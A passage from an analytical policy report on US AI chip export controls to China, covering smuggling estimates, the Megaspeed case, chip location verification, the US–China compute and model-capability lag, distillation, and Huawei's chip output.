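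- It added up publicly alleged cases, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled it up for cases that nobody detected. The median was 530,000.
- It estimated the number of sellers in China and their volumes, much as CNAS had done. The median was 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent.

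Trade statistics are a separate way to check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatches in trade data can also have innocent causes.

The only figure for 2026 is IFP's. According to *America's new chip controls*, IFP attributes about a fifth of China's supply to smuggling, which would be about 900,000 of 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The agreement between all these estimates is only mildly reassuring, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result and Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method.

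### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known test of whether the US government can enforce its rules. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, more than a third of all the alleged diversion that Epoch AI found.

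Megaspeed denies breaking the export rules, and a gap between import records and an inventory doesn't prove that chips went to China. Epoch AI's estimate therefore includes the possibility that none did.

The government responded slowly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department then held up the company's addition to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it. It listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on 23 November 2026, after the case had become a public scandal. By then Megaspeed had reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation.

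Even if investigators clear the company, the public went a year after the period covered by Bloomberg's figures without learning where 50,000 controlled chips were. The best public count came from Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in keeping the customer. The listing makes further legal purchases difficult, but it can't bring back any chips that have already gone to China.

### What location checks could add

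Export controls depend on someone being able to check who has a chip after its sale and whether it has moved. The controls provide no way to do this, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The Chip Security Act, which has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would require stronger tracking of advanced chips and make chip companies report suspected misuse, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

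Location verification is one way to track chips. A trusted server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Johor gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres from Johor, so the chip can't be in China.

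Such a check could have largely settled the question about Megaspeed's chips within days. It would also give BIS a list of chips to look for, so it wouldn't have to wait for journalists or informers. But a slow or missing reply wouldn't prove that a chip had moved, since a poor connection or a switched-off server could also cause one. BIS would still need inspectors and officials willing to act on what they found.

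Location checks would not restrict remote access to chips abroad, the largest foreign source of China's compute. A check on a chip in Johor would give the same result whether its user was Malaysian or Chinese. To enforce the remote access rule, BIS depends on data centres to identify their customers. Ansari considers this technically straightforward for a single provider but harder to coordinate across many.

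Finding out what the chips are used for is even harder. Software has identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in cooperative data centres. Meters built into the chips could record how much computation they do. Ansari cites estimates that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Neither tool would work on chips already running in China, whose owners have no reason to cooperate.

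### How wide is the compute gap?

The United States has six or seven times as much AI compute as China, by several rough counts. Using customs records and Chinese production data, Epoch AI found that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The Chinese share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk estimated in April that China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide, so the rest of the world, mostly the United States, had about six times as much.

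IFP's ratio of 16 is much higher. 80,000 Hours says it compares all AI computing power, while ServerNews says it compares computing power for training AI. The second description is more plausible, because 16 times IFP's own figure for China would be about 74 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the world total ChinaTalk gave in April.

On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, published projections of the ratio of compute installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms, including rented chips, under two policies. Under the transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the big American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the administration and Congress act against smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences.

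| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

The two starting figures, 7 and 6, probably differ because the transactional policy also involves some enforcement. The figure of 6 describes the gap without that enforcement. Rhodium Group treats closing off smuggling and unregulated rentals as a precondition for either policy, and this would widen the gap slightly before licensed rentals narrowed it again. Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two policies is more likely than either one, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

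If IFP's figures are right, doubling the gap to 12 would require stopping nearly every rental and nearly every new import of American chips. IFP expects China to have 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, of which about 65 per cent, or 5.7 million, would be American-designed. About 1.4 million of those are already in China, mostly through smuggling. If enforcement blocked all the rest, China would have 8.8 − 5.7 + 1.4 = 4.5 million, roughly half of what IFP expects. After the Megaspeed case, expecting such strict enforcement in 2027 looks optimistic.

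The earlier lag formula (ln R / ln G) converts the 2030 figures into time. If Chinese output grows slowly, strict enforcement widens the gap from 5-fold to 17-fold, which adds about five months to the lag if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and about 13 months if it grows threefold. If Chinese output grows quickly, strict enforcement widens the gap only from 3-fold to 5-fold, which adds about two months at the faster rate of compute growth and about six months at the slower one.

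## Have Chinese AI models fallen further behind?

Most measurements put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones, with no clear trend in the lag since mid-2024. The steady lag doesn't show that the controls failed, because Chinese developers kept getting American chips through rental and smuggling, and some seem to have trained on the outputs of American models. Stricter enforcement might have widened the lag. A few results from autumn 2026 suggest that it has started to grow, but they are too recent and inconsistent to rely on.

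### Measuring the lag in months

The capability lag is the age of the American model that the best Chinese model can match. Epoch AI calculates it from its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date when the best American score was no more than one point higher. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, and never fell below four months.

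A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model. In the second half of 2025, the leading models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored about 145, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. By December, no Chinese model had outscored OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier. The average lag over a year or more is therefore more informative than the lag on any one day.

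The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, rates models with a method used for school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), and chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

Using this method, CAISI (2026) found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, compared with 1,260 for GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro had a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

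DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, because both models get nearly everything right. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But outsiders can't check the private tests, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes its work as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI.

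Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released the next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was better than Opus 4.7 at coding, but CAISI found it well behind even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

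### Open models against closed ones

How far open models lag behind closed ones can differ from how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, because American companies also release open models and Alibaba offers its latest large model, Qwen 4, only through its own service. People often treat the two lags as the same because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and nearly all leading American ones are closed. The lag of Chinese models is more relevant to whether chip controls hold China back, while the lag of open models shows how soon anyone can download a capability.

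Epoch AI once put the average lag of open models at three months, compared with its figure of four months for the period since January 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and said the gap had narrowed over two years.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested hacking ability and estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.2.

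This is good evidence that the gap is narrowing in one dangerous skill, but AISI warns against generalizing to others. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched also predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

| Source | Comparison | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, general ability | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
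| CAISI | Chinese and American, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | Chinese and American, general ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Chinese and American, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, general ability | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open and closed, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
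| AISI | Open and closed, hacking | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4–7 months |

### DeepSeek in January 2025

The best-known claim that China had caught up came after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it came close to OpenAI's best model on several tests. Investors concluded that developers might need far fewer chips than previously assumed, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day.

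A training cost of $5.6 million caused the most excitement. DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier in its technical report on V3, the model underneath R1. It had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about eight weeks, or 2.788 million chip-hours, and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the cost of building R1 on top of V3. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s.

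In response, Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about as good as the leading American models would have been with half the compute. Together, these estimates imply that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as the American models of a year earlier. Amodei put the cost of his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, so V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted. He had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, but later measurements support his view of the lag.

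In a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After R1's release, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service for software developers, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand.

The episode is better evidence about the first version of the controls, which still allowed sales of the H800, than about the later ones. DeepSeek hasn't caught up since. In December 2025 its V3.2 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was then eight months old, and in April 2026 CAISI found that V4 Pro was also eight months behind.

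### Kimi K3 and its successors

People made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests (building the parts of websites that users see). Moonshot's own results were more modest. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Fable 5 on 12, according to the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

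A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the simulated network attack, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for about 20. K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2 and completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts. Its lag therefore depends heavily on the skill being tested, and the claim that it had "caught up" was true at most for some kinds of coding.

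The evidence from the autumn is contradictory. In October The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analysis by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, who put the gap at a record low of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Lea compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. A gap in test scores is a poor measure of a lag in months, especially if the test no longer separates the best models well.

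In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported a much wider gap on another index, from Artificial Analysis, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, which explains some of the gap. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, close to the average lag since 2023. Alibaba's Qwen 4 seems to have disappointed users. The November results are consistent with a growing lag, but one strong Chinese release could reverse them.

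### Has scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient?

Some critics think the controls have backfired by forcing Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips, and there is some evidence for this. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory and computation than longer ones, and wrote its own software to work around the H800's slow link. Z.ai built GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Lea credits part of China's progress to skill in adapting models to Chinese hardware.

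But a company with more chips can use the same methods. DeepSeek published V3's design in detail, and American developers were free to copy whatever worked. A method that both sides adopt leaves the compute gap unchanged. To make up for having one-sixth of the compute, a Chinese developer would need methods six times as efficient as its competitors'. If efficiency triples every year, it would have to be about 20 months ahead in algorithms and keep its methods secret.

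Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that having fewer chips for experiments also makes it harder for Chinese companies to attract Chinese researchers back from the United States. Another obstacle is that they pay only about an eighth as much as American companies. So scarcity probably does push developers to use chips more efficiently, but the same developers would very likely have built better models with more chips.

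Chinese models' low prices are weaker evidence of efficiency than they appear. AISI estimated that one of its long hacking tests cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developer's advertised prices, and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which did better. Lea describes a brutal price war among Chinese developers, so part of that difference is profit margin. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the test.

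The critics also argue that scarcity has pushed Chinese developers towards open weights. A company without enough chips to serve its customers gives up less revenue by letting others run its models. If this is right, the controls have helped to spread the capabilities they were meant to restrict. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because publishing a model also wins users and reputation abroad. Alibaba kept Qwen 4 closed while chips were still scarce, so scarcity isn't the only factor.

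### Copied answers and banned chips

Distillation shortens the measured lag, so the lag is a poor guide to what China's own compute can achieve. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation, and blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture.

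Distillation mainly replaces work done after pretraining, and the incentive to copy has grown with the cost of that work. Qian cites SemiAnalysis estimates that this work used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would use 55 per cent by late 2026.

Distillation also doesn't help equally with every skill. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did much worse at hacking than you'd expect from its other results. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking.

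Illegal chips could distort the lag in the same way. The US has never allowed China to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but The Information reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled ones to develop its next model. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched. In February 2026, an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, but wouldn't say how the government knew. Will DePue's informal analysis suggests that several Chinese developers trained models on Blackwell chips, though they could have rented the chips abroad.

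None of these claims has public proof. If they are true, the performance of the models concerned shows how badly officials enforced the controls, and is weak evidence of what well-enforced controls could do.

### The missing comparison

The controls are hard to judge mainly because nobody can observe how China would have done with unrestricted access to chips after 2022. The lag was longest in early 2024, when the controls had done little to reduce China's supply, and shorter in 2025, after BIS had tightened them. This is weak evidence that the controls don't work, because Chinese companies started late on large language models and would be expected to narrow the lag as they caught up. Without the controls, the lag might have shrunk to two months or disappeared.

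Two developers with unrestricted access to chips released models that scored lower than DeepSeek's R1 on Epoch AI's index, though the comparison is rough. R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3. Llama 4 Maverick, released that April by Meta, which has far more chips than DeepSeek, scored 132.7. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released that May, scored 134.9. So having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a good model, and Chinese developers' skill explains much of their success. The controls may still have had an effect, because the same skilled developers might have reached the frontier with Meta's chips.

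A tighter rule may also take a year or two to affect the lag, because a company with a stock of good chips can train competitive models for some time. DeepSeek, for example, released V3 more than a year after BIS banned new sales of the H800s it used to train the model.

Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a developer can run, so DeepSeek's trouble serving R1 would not have shown up in test scores. However, AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle, partly because state-owned firms ran their data centres badly. Poor management may have limited the use of Chinese models as much as the controls did.

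### What 2027 could show

The remote access rule took effect just as American companies were getting better at stopping distillation, so either could be the cause of a longer lag in 2027. Kyle Chan suggested to VOA that they could be told apart by timing, because blocking distillation soon slows the smaller updates between flagship models, while the chip rule mainly delays the flagships themselves. But safeguards against distillation may delay flagships too. A source quoted in The Business Times blamed them for part of the delay to Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which would have roughly 3 trillion parameters.

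Comparing Chinese developers with each other would be a better test of the new rule. If it works, the flagship models of Moonshot and Alibaba, which depend most on overseas data centres, should fall further behind than those of DeepSeek and Z.ai, on private tests as well as public ones. If all four developers fall behind by the same amount, distillation safeguards or faster American progress would be a better explanation. It would count strongly against the policy if Moonshot kept releasing a flagship every six months and the national lag stayed at six or seven months through 2027, despite strict enforcement and much less distillation.

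Most forecasts for 2027 rest on little evidence. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months if distillation becomes harder, but gives no source or calculation for the figure. The person familiar with Moonshot's operations thought that Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027, a year after K3. Lea expects the lag to shrink and doubts that the United States can keep its lead for long, based largely on the LiveBench scores.

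Rhodium Group projects that the compute gap in 2027 will be sevenfold under licensed rentals and twelvefold under strict enforcement. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the lag formula converts these gaps to rough lags of 9 and 11 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation has halved the lag. If it still did so in 2027, the lags would be four to six months. By these estimates, ending distillation would add more to the lag than moving from licensed rentals to strict enforcement.

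These estimates also depend on how useful Chinese chips become for training. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. DeepSeek and Z.ai are working with Huawei to build such systems.

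## Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

The controls almost certainly increase demand for Chinese AI chips and give Chinese developers a reason to write software for them. But Chinese companies can't make nearly enough chips to replace the ones they can't buy, mainly because they lack fast memory and the best chipmaking machines. How much the chip controls help China's industry therefore depends on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment, which have large gaps. If those gaps remain, critics who say the chip controls speed up China's industry could be right in the 2030s.

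### A protected market for Huawei

In May 2025, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent at the start of the Biden administration to 50 per cent. A year later he put it at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That figure can only refer to legal sales, since Chinese companies were still smuggling and renting Nvidia chips.

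US export controls shield Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition, much like the tariffs governments often use to protect a young industry until it can compete. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei even if Huawei's chips are worse. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. It can spend that money on developing better chips.

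The controls also weaken Nvidia's dominance in software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes switching to another company's chips slow and expensive. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. By April 2026, however, DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to it. V4 shows that Huawei's chips can run a leading model, though DeepSeek may still have used Nvidia's to train it. Epoch AI thinks a feedback loop could develop, in which Chinese developers find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and more developers switch.

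The remote access rule already seems to be having this effect. Mint reports that the rule will lead Alibaba to train its Qwen models increasingly on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. The article also cites a forecast by the bank UBS that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. That share could rise because China makes more chips or because it imports fewer, so the forecast is weak evidence of how much compute China will have.

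The critics' most serious worry is that the United States will lose its leverage over China's chip supply. Nick Brown, who co-founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, explains in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that the United States can cut off access to rented chips at any moment and can refuse to export more, but has very little influence over chips that China makes with its own supply chain. If China becomes self-sufficient, American chip controls can no longer delay its AI, and Washington can no longer offer to relax them in exchange for concessions.

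### Dependence and the H200 decision

Huang and others who favour sales conclude that the United States should keep China dependent on American chips. They argue that each Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei sale and keeps Chinese developers on CUDA. If relations get worse, Washington can stop the sales, leaving Chinese companies with no good alternative. David Sacks's view that the country with the most users of its technology will win supports the same conclusion.

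The H200 seemed to suit this strategy when President Trump allowed its sale in December 2025, because it was older than the chips American companies were buying but better than anything Huawei made. The Institute for Progress noted at the time that Huawei didn't plan to match it until the end of 2027, according to Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working*. The Cipher Brief describes the sales as an attempt to keep some leverage over China. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) recounts that Trump emphasised the government's 25 per cent share of the proceeds. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026.

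Keeping China dependent on American chips gives Washington leverage only if it might cut off the supply, and that possibility gives Beijing a reason to want its own chips, whichever chips are sold. Counterspin's *Lies, Damn lies, and So Long and Thanks for all the Sanctions* reports that Christophe Fouquet, who runs ASML, says China relied on the company's machines for almost 30 years because it expected to keep its access. ASML earns a lot from China, so Fouquet has an interest in arguing for sales, but his point is a good one. It also suggests that selling chips now can't restore the old dependence, because Chinese buyers have seen how quickly US policy can change.

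Beijing also wanted self-sufficiency well before 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei released CANN in 2018. The controls may still have increased China's effort. A third national fund, launched in May 2024, had $47.5 billion to invest (Jordamøn, 2026, *Two Can Play at That Game*), but it's impossible to say how large it would have been without the controls.

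Sales of the H200 nearly tested the argument that access to American chips keeps China dependent on them, but Beijing turned the chips away. Chinese customs agents were told to block them in January 2026, the same month the United States eased its licensing policy. Shanghai and other cities had begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese companies.

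Beijing's behaviour has two other possible explanations. Jordamøn argues that Washington's repeated reversals taught Chinese planners not to rely on American chips. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis suspected in 2025 that China's apparent lack of interest in the weaker H20 was a tactic to get permission for a better chip. That explanation fits the H200 less well, because Beijing blocked it even though it was much better than the H20. Whatever the reason, American sales can't hold back Huawei if the Chinese government won't let companies buy the chips.

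### How many chips can Huawei make?

Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that it can't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The price of its Ascend 950PR chip had already risen by about 20 per cent by May. In the short run, then, any extra demand that the controls create raises the price of Huawei's chips without greatly increasing output.

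Estimates of its output vary widely:

| Year | Huawei's AI chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200,000 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | about 800,000 | Huawei's plan, as Bloomberg reported it |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |
| 2027 | 4 million | Council on Foreign Relations (a deliberately generous assumption) |

AI Frontiers reports that Lutnick gave his figure to Congress in mid-2025. *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025) reports that Huawei plans to make up to 1.6 million dies. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's recent AI chips each contain two. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed output of 800,000 chips for 2025 and described this as double the highest public estimate, so sceptics have underestimated Huawei before. But even if it made 4 million chips in 2027, Huawei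 would produce only 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Much of Huawei's growth also came from foreign parts. In 2024 it used a shell company to buy about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC. Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. They acquired around 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them and expects it to use them up in 2026.

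Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, about 510,000 need stockpiled or smuggled HBM and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 are 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. Huawei designed the 950PR for the part of running a model that needs the least memory bandwidth. This avoids the HBM shortage but makes the chip less useful for other work.

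All these chips are much slower than Nvidia's. The 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT on 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Feith's figures are similar, at five to eight times today and possibly 17 times by 2027.

Huawei does better on other measures. If a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in its newest design. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's greatest strength, but Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well such a large system works.

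### Yields and memory

Faulty chips are part of the problem. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A that work is e^(−DA), so larger dies fail much more often. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The same formula gives 18 per cent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 910C and 35 per cent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer 950. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller, though that left less room for processing circuits.

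SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes most of Huawei's processors, does not disclose its actual yields. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) cites an estimate that as few as 20 per cent of the chips from SMIC's newest process work, and that the process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent.

For now, memory limits China's AI chip production more than SMIC's capacity does. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei's dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. It expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips.

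People disagree most about how quickly this will change. In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum calls China's lag in memory "one cycle, not one decade" and claims that CXMT is already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, which SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. Later reports make that hard to believe. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping its own from a source it hadn't named. Mint reports that CXMT has started making HBM3, an older generation, but that only a fifth of it is usable.

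In its forecast for 2028, Epoch AI assumes that CXMT devotes more than three times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly eight times what Chinese HBM allows in 2026 but still about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Its total advantage, the product of the two, would fall from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

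Epoch AI's forecast is uncertain, but even at the end of its range most favourable to Huawei, the company's output stays below 5 per cent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which is at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028 but several times China's entire stock of AI compute today. So the controls could leave China far behind the United States without keeping its compute below a dangerous level.

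### Why chipmaking equipment matters more than demand

Higher demand leads to more chips only if factories can expand. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million Huawei chips a year and Huawei can make 1 million. If a ban on foreign chips raises that demand to 4 million, Huawei will still make 1 million until its suppliers can buy or build more chipmaking machines. If they can buy all the machines they want, the extra demand helps pay for the expansion. Strong controls on chipmaking equipment therefore weaken the objection that chip controls speed up China's own chip industry.

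Controls on chipmaking equipment have already made a large difference. SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2019 if the Dutch government hadn't blocked the sale under American pressure. AI Frontiers argues that with EUV machines SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. If that is right, American policy as a whole has slowed China's chip industry, even if the controls on chips alone have given it more customers.

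Without EUV, SMIC uses an older technique, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. DUV light has a longer wavelength, so SMIC has to expose the finest layers two to four times to get the same detail. This takes longer and causes more defects, but it works well enough for Huawei's chips. Ball (2025) testified to Congress that all of China's advanced AI chips and HBM depend on ASML's machines.

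Brown estimates that China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that the machines bought in 2024 alone could process several million advanced wafers. SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for 2026 is only 720,000 wafers a year, so lithography isn't the main limit yet. Brown focuses on it because he expects China to learn to make the other chipmaking machines sooner, which would leave lithography as the last obstacle.

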